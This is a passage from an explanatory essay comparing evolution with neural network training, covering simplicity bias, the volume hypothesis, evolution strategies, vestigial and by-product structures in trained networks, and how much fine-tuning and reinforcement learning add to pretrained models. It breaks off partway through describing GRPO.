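Inert parts help explain the difference in size. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 1 or −1. If a function needs particular values for 10 of them and the other 90 are inert, 2⁹⁰ settings produce it. If a function needs particular values for 20 weights, only 2⁸⁰ settings produce it, about a thousand times fewer. A random setting is therefore more likely to produce the function that needs fewer particular values.

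RNA works in a similar way. Two unpaired positions can hold any of 16 combinations of letters, but two paired positions can hold only six. A shape with three extra pairs is therefore compatible with about 1/19 as many sequences as one of the same length without them. The number of compatible sequences is only a rough guide to the size of a shape's neutral set, because a compatible sequence may fold into another shape.

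*The structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (Dingle, Schaper and Louis, 2015) reports that 5% of the shapes for 20-letter RNA account for 58% of the sequences. These shapes have, on average, about 26 times as many sequences as the others. Shapes found in nature also tend to have large neutral sets, meaning that many sequences fold into them. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) reviews comparisons of natural RNA with random sequences of the same length. The natural shapes were typically among the more frequent ones, and their neutral sets were about as large as those of shapes from random sequences.

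Natural selection can favour a shape only after mutation has produced it, so it may miss the best shapes if they are rare. Suppose a population has 10,000 new mutants per generation. A useful shape that arises in one mutant in 1,000 will appear in the first generation, while a better one that arises in one mutant in 10 billion will take about a million generations. By then, the more frequent shape may have spread through the population. In simulations by Schaper and Louis, the time before a shape first appeared varied by ten orders of magnitude across shapes.

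Selection still matters. Viroids are an exception to the match between natural and random RNA, and their shapes seem to show the effects of selection. Even where the match is good, selection may have determined which of the frequent shapes persisted.

Louis and other researchers have extended the argument to bodies, suggesting that symmetry is common in biology partly because a short set of genetic instructions can generate a symmetrical shape. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) adds another explanation, that many physical constraints are simple, so the best solution is often simple too. A symmetrical body on its own is therefore weak evidence for the genetic explanation.

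### Do networks have the same bias?

Louis and colleagues later tested this idea on neural networks in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2023). They studied networks with seven inputs, each either 0 or 1. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or ways to assign an output of 0 or 1 to each combination. They measured a function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. Networks with random weights produced simple functions far more often than complex ones.

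They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples, and picking one at random would do no better than guessing. The trained networks did much better when the correct function was simple.

To check that the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using much larger random starting weights in networks with a particular activation function. The networks still fit the training examples but did worse on new ones when the correct function was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but complex functions are so much more numerous that this bias wasn't enough to offset their number.

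Some researchers conclude that gradient descent itself contributes little to generalization. The volume hypothesis holds that most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so almost any method of finding one will work. One way to test this is to try random weights until a network fits the training data, then check how well it does on new data.

Peleg and Hein did this in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) and found that gradient descent gave clearly better networks. But their method works only for tiny datasets, and they used at most 32 examples. Another group estimated volumes on larger datasets and found that typical solutions were often as good as those from gradient descent.

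In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile these results. They used networks in which each weight was either 1 or −1, and estimated how many of the weight settings that fit every training image reach each level of accuracy on new images. For the simplest of their three designs, the table shows the most common accuracy among those settings and the accuracy after gradient descent.

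| Task | Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 points |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 points |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 points |

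The difference between gradient descent and the typical random solution shrinks with more data, as it did for most of the designs Pakman and colleagues tested. They conclude that gradient descent matters most when data is scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data increases. But this conclusion depends on how they measure the advantage. On the handwritten digits, the typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by that measure the advantage grew. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

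*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) also proves that the volume hypothesis can fail in matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in for a neural network. When the layers are wide enough compared with the depth, most solutions that fit the data do badly on new data, and gradient descent is necessary to find a good one.

Nobody can run the random test on a language model because matches are too rare. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of closely matching the predictions of Pythia 31M, a very small language model. They think that network design accounts for most of the bias towards simple functions, but they reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume.

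Some evidence suggests that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have a similar bias. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights strongly favour functions whose output rarely changes when one symbol of the input changes. The theory predicts that transformers will in practice be unable to learn FIRST, a function that depends only on the first symbol. But trained transformers did learn it on inputs of practical length, so a bias in random weights doesn't always determine what training can find.

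A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on inputs that contained random errors. When the correct function was designed to mislead them, they generally learned a simpler one instead.

### What hidden variation is good for

Differences that have no visible effect under present conditions can become useful when conditions change. Biologists call such differences within a population cryptic or hidden genetic variation.

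Suppose one in 10,000 members of a population carries a hidden variant that will give a 10% advantage in a new environment. After the change, the variant becomes the majority in about 97 generations. If nobody carries it, the population must wait for a mutation. With a million births per generation and one such mutation per billion births, the mutation appears about once in 1,000 generations. By Haldane's 2s approximation, only about one in five of these mutants avoids dying out by chance, so the average wait for a mutation that survives is around 5,000 generations.

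In 2011, Eric Hayden, Evandro Ferrada and Andreas Wagner tested whether hidden variation helps populations adapt, using ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. They let populations of a ribozyme accumulate mutations while selecting for its usual activity, then selected for activity on a new target molecule. These populations adapted faster than one without the accumulated mutations, because some of their hidden variants already happened to suit the new target.

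In living things, some proteins can hide the effects of genetic variation. One of them, Hsp90, helps many other proteins hold their shape. In 1998, Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that fruit flies with reduced Hsp90 sometimes developed deformed eyes, wings or legs. The type of deformity depended on the flies' ancestry, which suggests that the gene variants responsible were already present. After several generations of selective breeding, the deformities appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90.

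Later work showed that reducing Hsp90 can also make transposons more active in fruit flies, so some of the differences may have come from new mutations instead. A 2013 study of the Mexican tetra gave further support for hidden variation. When researchers blocked Hsp90 in surface fish, the fish varied more in eye size. The fish that first entered the caves may therefore have carried hidden variants for smaller eyes.

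A training run has no such reserve, because it has only one set of weights at a time. In this respect it resembles the population that moves like a blind ant. A developer could train several networks from different random seeds and keep whichever adapts best to a new task, as Saphra's work on text classifiers suggests. But repeating a full pretraining run is very expensive, so fine-tuning usually has to start from a single point in the neutral set. Which point it is may affect what the model can learn easily, just as lysine is easier to reach from AGA than from CGA.

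### Evolution strategies and gradients

Evolution strategies, a type of training method, come closer to having a population. At each step, the program makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's weights and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored well. The copies exist for only one step, so no hidden variation builds up.

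The method improves the average score of all the copies, not the score of the network at the centre. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation σ, the average loss is approximately

L + ½σ² × (sum of the curvatures)

so a sharp solution has a worse average. In the example y = uvx with σ = 0.1, the average loss is about 0.01 at u = v = 1 and 0.08 at u = 4 and v = 0.25, although the network at the centre has zero loss in both cases.

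Joel Lehman and colleagues tested this effect in 2018 on a simulated humanoid that learned to walk. They added random noise to the trained networks' weights and measured how well the humanoid still walked. Networks trained with evolution strategies were more robust than those trained with a gradient-based method or a simple genetic algorithm. Evolution strategies therefore do more than estimate the ordinary gradient noisily, at least when the noise they add to the weights during training is large enough to matter.

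*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reported using random changes to fine-tune all the weights of Qwen and Llama models, with only about 30 noisy copies of the model per step. Researchers had doubted for years that random changes could train models with billions of weights. On an arithmetic puzzle, the method did better than standard reinforcement learning, and its results varied less between runs. The models had already had ordinary pretraining, which probably made good changes much easier to find.

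*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained with evolution strategies came close to those trained with the gradient-based method GRPO on maths and reasoning, but lost far more of their earlier abilities. Evolution strategies changed many more of the weights than GRPO did, and the total change was orders of magnitude larger.

The random noise may explain this. With 30 copies and a billion weights, only about 0.02% of a step's length typically points along the gradient, and the rest is random movement. This movement does little harm on the scored task but can damage abilities the new score doesn't test, much as random changes moved w₂ in the earlier two-weight network.

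### Different internals behind the same picture

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared the internals of evolved and trained networks. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program mutated the small networks that drew them. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs the pixel's colour. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train networks with equivalent layouts to draw the same pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

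The evolved and trained networks produced almost identical pictures of a skull but had different internals. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth while the rest of the face stayed coherent. Similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured, because it computed related parts of the picture separately, and entangled, because single weights affected unrelated features. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could make it harder for them to generalise or learn new things.

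The experiment shows that networks with the same outputs can differ greatly inside, but not that evolution generally produces tidier networks than gradient descent. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and the site's visitors had no fixed target. The skull's ancestors were other pictures that someone had found interesting. Visitors may also have preferred networks whose mutations gave sensible variations, since those gave them better pictures to choose from next.

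An earlier experiment suggests that the fixed target is part of the explanation. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley tried to re-evolve Picbreeder images by scoring networks on how closely they matched the finished picture. The attempts usually failed, even though they used the same kind of mutation as Picbreeder. Natural selection, like Picbreeder, has no finished picture to match, but it lacks visitors who choose what looks interesting.

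The networks were also tiny, and each had to draw only one picture. A language model must predict trillions of different tokens with the same weights, which may favor reusing its internal parts. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of network from the same starting point, on the same varied data and with the same score throughout.

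## Do trained networks keep vestiges and by-products, as organisms do?

Some parts of an organism can be explained only by its history. A vestige is a structure that has lost the function it once served, such as the remnant in humans of a gene for making vitamin C. A by-product arose as a side effect of something else, and selection never favoured it directly. Both are easy to mistake for useful parts, in organisms and possibly in trained networks.

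### The spandrels of San Marco

Richard Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked this mistake in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. The four spandrels come with the arches, and artists used each one for a mosaic of an evangelist. The mosaics fit so well that the spaces might seem to exist for their sake.

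Gould and Lewontin's biological examples include the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. According to a museum label, the animal may have used them to get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin accept that it used them for something, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so the question is why they shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

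In another example, David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males became less aggressive each time. Barash concluded that males guard their mates most closely while another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds may simply have recognised the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

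Critics usually reply that Gould and Lewontin were attacking a caricature, since biologists already accepted that drift and side effects occur. Gould and Lewontin answered that biologists admit these alternatives in principle but rarely consider them in practice. Gould later stressed in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the target was the idea that selection explains everything about organisms, not natural selection itself.

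Defenders of adaptationism, the approach that Gould and Lewontin criticised, also argue that asking about a trait's purpose is a good way to find testable ideas, even if some traits have none. Organs as intricate as the eye are very unlikely to be side effects. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that even the church is a poor example, because its builders could have filled those corners in other ways and chose a shape that suited mosaics. He may be right, but a plausible purpose isn't evidence that selection favoured a trait.

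### Complexity without improvement

A part can also become essential without ever having improved anything. In 1999, Arlin Stoltzfus described how this can happen in a theory called constructive neutral evolution. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory.

The process starts with unused capacity. Suppose protein A works well alone, and protein B happens to stick to it without any effect. A mutation that would normally make A unstable is now harmless, because B holds A in shape. If drift spreads this mutation, A comes to depend on B, and selection begins to remove mutations that damage B. The organism now needs two proteins to do a job that one used to do equally well.

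Gene duplication can have the same result. Suppose a plant gene has a coding part and two switches, one that turns it on in leaves and one in roots. Duplication produces a second copy of all three parts. If each of the six parts is equally likely to break, the first break has a two in three chance of hitting a switch.

If the first break hits the leaf switch of copy 1, copy 2 must keep working in leaves, so only three further breaks are harmless. Two of them would make copy 1 useless. The third, in copy 2's root switch, would leave the plant needing copy 1 for roots and copy 2 for leaves. The first break has a 2/3 chance of hitting a switch, so the chance of ending up with two essential genes is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%, even though the second gene never provided any benefit.

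A dependency is unlikely to be reversed because that takes an exact repair. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* explains that complexity tends to rise when more of the possible mutations would add a dependency than remove one. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* cites an experiment by Gregory Finnigan and colleagues on a ring of proteins in fungi. They reconstructed ancestral proteins and found that one could do the work of two modern proteins, each of which had lost the ability to fill some positions in the ring.

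Ordinary pretraining probably can't work this way, because it has no random mutations to change weights that don't affect the loss. But a network can still come to depend on a useless part because the rest of the network adjusts to it.

Suppose one unit needlessly adds 3 to an output, and training then teaches another unit to subtract 3. Removing either unit alone causes an error of 3, but removing both changes nothing. A researcher who tested only the first unit would think it was important. Weight decay would slowly shrink such a pair, unless the units were also useful for something else.

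### Explaining only the finished network

In The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who study only finished networks are likely to invent purposes for what they find. She compares their explanations to just-so stories, such as Kipling's tale of how the leopard got his spots. A language model first learns mostly which words tend to follow each other, then learns more complex patterns. Some structures from early training may remain after the model stops using them.

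Her essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* gives an example from biology. The prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings unique to each female. European naturalists assumed the markings were camouflage, but later evidence suggested that they help the bird recognise eggs that cuckoo finches have laid in its nest. For instance, when birds of this kind spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lost their intricate markings.

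In a September 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra extended the argument to experiments that change a finished network. Shutting off a neuron may ruin the model's French only because the neuron interacts strongly with other parts, as the two cancelling units do. She recommends checking whether a structure and an ability arise together during training. This is difficult for most commercial models because their developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), but several open models, including the Pythia series, have them.

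To show that a structure in a trained network is a vestige, researchers need to intervene on it twice, once to show that the network relied on it earlier in training and once to show that the network no longer does. Without the early test, they can't tell a vestige from a by-product that never did anything. The late test has to rule out backups, which can take over when a working part is disabled and make it look unused.

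### Neurons that respond to one class

Saphra's example of a possible vestige in the Quanta interview comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with the index

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average output for its favourite class and b is its average output for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

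Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty to the loss that grew with the average selectivity index, and trained 20 networks at each penalty strength. In ResNet18, a network trained on small photographs of 200 kinds of object, a moderate penalty lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Still stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity always reduced accuracy.

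The network could have preserved selectivity by spreading the signal for a class over several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity, and found that its selectivity also fell.

Preventing neurons from becoming selective improved performance in only one of the three networks, although Saphra told Quanta, without that qualification, that it improves performance. Another network, trained on ten kinds of object, kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost about two points when selectivity fell nearly to zero. The third lost half a point when selectivity fell by a factor of five. The networks evidently learned more selectivity than they needed, but these results don't show whether the excess had been useful earlier in training.

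In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined whether such neurons have a use earlier in training. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 passes (epochs) through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the early and middle layers, the neurons' class selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, fell over the next few and then levelled off. It stayed high in the last layers, where it is needed to choose a class.

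They silenced the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers at different points in training. This did more harm in the first few epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. They also penalized selectivity much more strongly than Leavitt and Morcos had found safe. Networks penalized from the start did significantly worse throughout training, but when the penalty began after the first epoch or later, they did nearly as well as ordinary networks.

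Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in these layers are vestiges of early training. They suggest that a new network behaves almost like a single layer, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones. As evidence, they found that the early and late layers represented images similarly during the first epochs.

The evidence is good but has gaps. At every stage, silencing random neurons did more harm than silencing selective ones, so the selective neurons were never the most important. A weak penalty on selectivity had about the same effect whether it began at the start or after epoch 5. When a strong penalty ended after the first few epochs, networks recovered, but this took more than 20 epochs, so early selectivity may speed up learning without being essential. A strong penalty on a new network might also disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity.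 Applying an equally strong penalty to an irrelevant property would help test this.

High selectivity in the early and middle layers therefore nearly meets the criterion for a vestige. The neurons don't meet it, because silencing enough of them still reduces the finished network's accuracy. They resemble the human tailbone, which no longer supports a tail but still anchors muscles.

### Attention that follows grammar

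BERT is an older type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues asked whether BERT needs this syntactic attention.

In BERT models trained from three random seeds, attention abruptly began to link syntactically related words more often after about 20,000 steps, as the loss began to fall sharply. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at BLiMP, a test in which they must prefer a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. But across 25 fully trained BERT models, the frequency of these links did not correlate significantly with BLiMP scores or with the loss.

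Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised syntactic attention. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. Random guessing would score 50% on BLiMP.

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

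Penalising syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the ability normally depends on this structure. The lack of correlation between the two among finished models had been misleading, perhaps because those models all had enough syntactic attention. But rewarding it throughout training made the loss much worse.

The benefit of a brief early penalty is less certain. Chen and colleagues chose the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest test loss of those they tried, and its advantage was no longer significant with longer training. But the timing of the penalty clearly mattered. After about 6,000 steps with the penalty, the models began to rely on a different strategy. If the penalty lasted much beyond that point, they never showed the usual jump in syntactic attention, even after the penalty ended. The models did worst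 when the penalty ended while they were changing strategies.

These experiments penalised syntactic attention from the start of training. To test whether it becomes a vestige, researchers would have to introduce the penalty after the model had learned grammar. The existing evidence suggests it stays useful. In 2019 Elena Voita and colleagues found that removing syntactic heads from a finished model did more harm than removing other heads. Saphra cautions that removing a part may harm a network even when the network no longer needs it, but until someone shows that this is happening here, syntactic attention doesn't count as a vestige.

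### Features that form before they help

In some networks, a structure appears well before it has a visible use. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on ten tasks with exact answers, such as adding binary numbers. Across more than 18,000 training runs, six of the tasks showed a clear pattern in which the loss barely improved as training compute increased, then dropped quickly.

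Naidu and colleagues looked inside the models for the intermediate results that a standard method would use. In binary addition, one of these is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when both digits are 1. They trained a probe, a simple formula w·x + b, to read the carry from the model's internal representation x. Even before the loss began to drop, the probe read the carry better from the model in training than from an untrained one. They call such intermediate results quiet features.

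To find out whether the models used these features, they replaced x with

x − ((w·x + b) / |w|²) w

This is the smallest change that makes the probe's prediction a fifty-fifty guess. The table compares its effect on accuracy with the effect of removing a random direction from the representation.

| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 16-digit numbers | Carry | −41.2 |
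| Adding 64-digit numbers | Carry | −75.1 |
| Multiplying 16-digit numbers | Carry | −20.3 |
| Searching a graph of 11 points | List of points still to visit | −43.6 |
| Finding the stretch of 64 numbers with the largest sum | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Adding 16-digit numbers | Next digit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Adding 32-digit numbers | Next digit of the first number | −92.7 |
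| Adding 64-digit numbers | Next digit of the first number | −6.4 |

Most of the quiet features were needed in the end, but the results for the next digit are erratic. With 16-digit numbers, the model may have been able to get that digit another way.

Quiet features are therefore the reverse of vestiges, since they appear before they are useful. In models trained with the most compute, many quiet features later became harder for the probes to read again. Naidu and colleagues suggest that these models may have found other ways to represent the same information.

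### How can a gradient build a feature that doesn't help yet?

If a feature had no effect on the loss, its gradient would be zero, and gradient descent could not build it directly. Naidu and colleagues suggest that a task such as addition is nearly all-or-nothing, so learning some of the steps lowers the loss very little until the rest are in place. Even a very small improvement can provide a gradient.

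In a simple example, a network outputs the product of two weights, a and b, and the correct output is 1. The loss is ½(1 − ab)². Both weights start at 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.01. At first, the gradient for each weight is roughly minus the other weight, so the larger one weight is, the faster the other grows.

| Step | a and b | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
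| About 230 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| About 570 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

In the first 230 steps, both weights grow tenfold while the loss falls by only 2%, so a graph of the loss would look nearly flat. If both weights had started at exactly zero, their gradients would have stayed at zero, but random starting weights make this unlikely.

Natural selection would have difficulty doing the same. The first step lowers the loss by about two millionths, and random genetic drift would far outweigh a fitness advantage of that size in a population of 10,000.

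A feature may also form because it helps with something else. A language model that learned to track plural nouns in order to choose verbs could later use the same information to choose pronouns. Biologists call it exaptation when a trait becomes useful for something other than what it was selected for. This explanation is less likely for the models of Naidu and colleagues, because each learned only one task.

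### Watching features come and go

Pretraining on ordinary text involves far more features than any of these experiments. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) follows tens of thousands of them in two Pythia models, with about 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, across 32 checkpoints from the untrained model to step 143,000. The method finds recurring patterns in a model's internal representations and estimates the strength of each at every checkpoint.

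Some features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Training never gave them a function, so they are leftovers but not vestiges. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token usually appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help continue a repeated sequence appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

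Once formed, most features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Because 11 of those checkpoints came before step 1,000, a feature that formed at step 1,000 could be present at no more than 66% of them. If it was present at more than 60%, it lasted almost to the end. The method measures whether a feature is present, but not whether the model still uses it.

Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature helped the smaller model choose the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Three features were the most important in turn. When a later feature replaced an earlier one as the most important, the earlier one could have become a vestige, or it could have kept helping to choose the verb. Removing each feature before and after the change would help to show which happened.

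The clearest case of a network outgrowing one of its parts is a one-layer network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorised the training examples, then slowly learned a general method based on a few wave patterns. The researchers tested the network after erasing either these waves or everything else from its output. Early in training, erasing the waves barely worsened its answers on the training examples, so the network was relying on memory. Later, before the network did well on new sums, keeping only the waves gave better answers than the full output.

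By then the memorised material was hurting performance on new sums, though it may still have helped a little on the training examples. It is closer to a vestige than the selective neurons are, but weight decay removed it. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) proposes more generally that a circuit (a group of parts that work together) disappears when the loss supports it less strongly than weight decay erodes it. The paper calls training a form of "Darwinian selection" among circuits, though the term applies only loosely because circuits don't reproduce.

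If the rule is right, lasting vestiges should be most common in networks with little or no weight decay, or where an old part still has some minor use.

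## Where do abilities and behaviours come from that were never tested?

People can learn calculus, although it was invented too recently for selection to have adapted the brain for it. Language models also have abilities that their developers never set out to train. In both cases the ability may be a by-product of something that selection or training favoured. The same reasoning applies to motives, because a score that depends only on behaviour may not determine what a system will want in new conditions.

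### Wallace's problem

Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Darwin, but in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) he argued that it couldn't explain the human mind. Selection makes an animal only a little better than its competitors, and it can't build an organ before the organ is useful. Yet prehistoric skulls were about as large as modern ones, and the hunter-gatherers of Wallace's day had brains nearly as large as those of European mathematicians. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's (about 30 cubic inches) would have been enough for the lives they led.

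Wallace guessed that a good mathematician might have more than a thousand times the mathematical ability of someone who counted only to three or five, though their brains might differ in size by no more than six to five. He inferred that mathematical ability must have been latent in early humans. He argued similarly about the hand and the singing voice, and concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, much as farmers had bred the dairy cow.

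Some of Wallace's evidence was prejudice. He claimed that "savage" languages had no words for abstract ideas and that hunting took no more forethought than a jaguar shows. If hunter-gatherers used their brains for demanding work, most of the supposed surplus in brain capacity disappears.

On 27 March 1869, Darwin wrote to Wallace that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child", meaning natural selection. After reading an early version of Wallace's argument, Darwin replied on 14 April 1869 that he differed "grievously" and saw no need for an additional cause.

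Darwin answered publicly in *The Descent of Man* that early humans had needed their intelligence. They used observation, memory, imagination and reason to make weapons, traps and boats, and to discover fire. He also quoted the philosopher Chauncey Wright, whose review of Wallace, *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), suggested that even slight skill in language might take more brain power than the greatest skill in anything else. If so, a brain that can handle conversation already has much of what mathematics requires. Darwin argued similarly that a hand able to throw a stone accurately or chip a flint could, with practice, make almost anything.

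The brain's high energy use also counts against Wallace, because selection would probably have shrunk a brain whose extra size did nothing. Early humans must have been using theirs, though we can't tell from its size what they used it for. Wallace's argument would also apply to other animals. Parrots can learn English words and sea lions can learn to balance balls, but few people conclude that someone prepared them for these tasks.

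### By-products and exaptation

Darwin's answer explains the size of the brain better than it explains people's ability to do calculus. To explain that ability, most biologists would now add that selection favours mechanisms, and a mechanism can usually do more than the tasks that made it useful. For example, someone who can count ten goats by reciting number words in order needs only more words to count a thousand. A brain that could count only to ten would need something extra to impose that limit.

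Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term exaptation in 1982 for traits that selection did not build for their present use, and they distinguished two sources. Some exaptations once had a different function, as feathers probably did, since some dinosaurs had them long before any could fly. Others began as by-products with no function. The gaps between the skull bones of a newborn mammal let its head change shape during birth, but birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have such gaps too, which suggests that the gaps did not evolve to help with birth.

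Gould and Vrba thought much of what the human brain does today is exaptation. They compared the brain to a computer that a factory buys to process its payroll but that can also do statistics and play noughts and crosses. On this view, prehistoric people had a latent ability for mathematics, which became an exaptation only when someone began to benefit from it.

Critics object that nearly every trait would count as an exaptation, because evolution always starts from existing parts. Selection also modifies a trait once it has a new use. The shape of flight feathers, for example, suits flying but would make little difference to warmth.

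Culture can change a skill to fit the brain. People tend to keep the notations they find easy to learn and use, which is one reason we no longer multiply with Roman numerals. Some of the fit between brains and mathematics therefore comes from changes to mathematics.

### How little fine-tuning has to change

If pretraining leaves abilities in a model that need only a little adjustment, fine-tuning should have little to add. Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta tested this in 2020. They restricted fine-tuning to

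θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the full list of pretrained weights and z is a short list of numbers that training can change. P is a fixed random table that spreads each change in z over all the weights. They then looked for the shortest z that gave at least 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

The language model RoBERTa has hundreds of millions of weights, but tuning about 200 numbers was enough for a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Tasks needed fewer numbers after longer pretraining, and larger models also tended to need fewer.

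Geometry helps to explain how so few numbers can be enough. Suppose a model has three weights, and every setting on a certain flat plane solves the task. A line through the starting point in a random direction will almost always cross that plane, so training needs to adjust only one number, the distance along the line. If a task imposes 200 independent conditions on the weights, training along about 200 random directions should usually be enough, and the remaining directions are free. Real solution sets are curved, so this is only approximate.

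The test was also fairly lenient. About two-thirds of the sentence pairs mean the same thing, so a model that always answered yes would get about 68% right. Full fine-tuning gets about 90%, and the target was 90% of that, or 81%, so the 200 numbers had to add only about 13 percentage points. Still, 200 numbers of 32 bits each can hold only 6,400 bits, so nearly everything the model knew about English must have come from pretraining.

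In 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported that the smallest possible adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Such an adapter changes a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights by adjusting 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. They pointed out that marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, so this kind of training gives the adapter little to store.

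### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning or bring it out?

Developers train today's reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The models then do much better at maths and coding. Researchers disagree about whether the models learn to solve new kinds of problem or just become more likely to produce solutions that pretraining already made possible.

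Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). The invented two-problem example below shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
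| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does better with one attempt but can no longer solve B at all.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models, on maths, coding and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but with more attempts the base models, which hadn't had that training, caught up and then overtook them. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

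Lucky guesses could inflate such scores, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one solution was valid. They conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Training on another model's worked solutions did add new ones.

The usual training method, GRPO, helps to explain the result. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the program gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates

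advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

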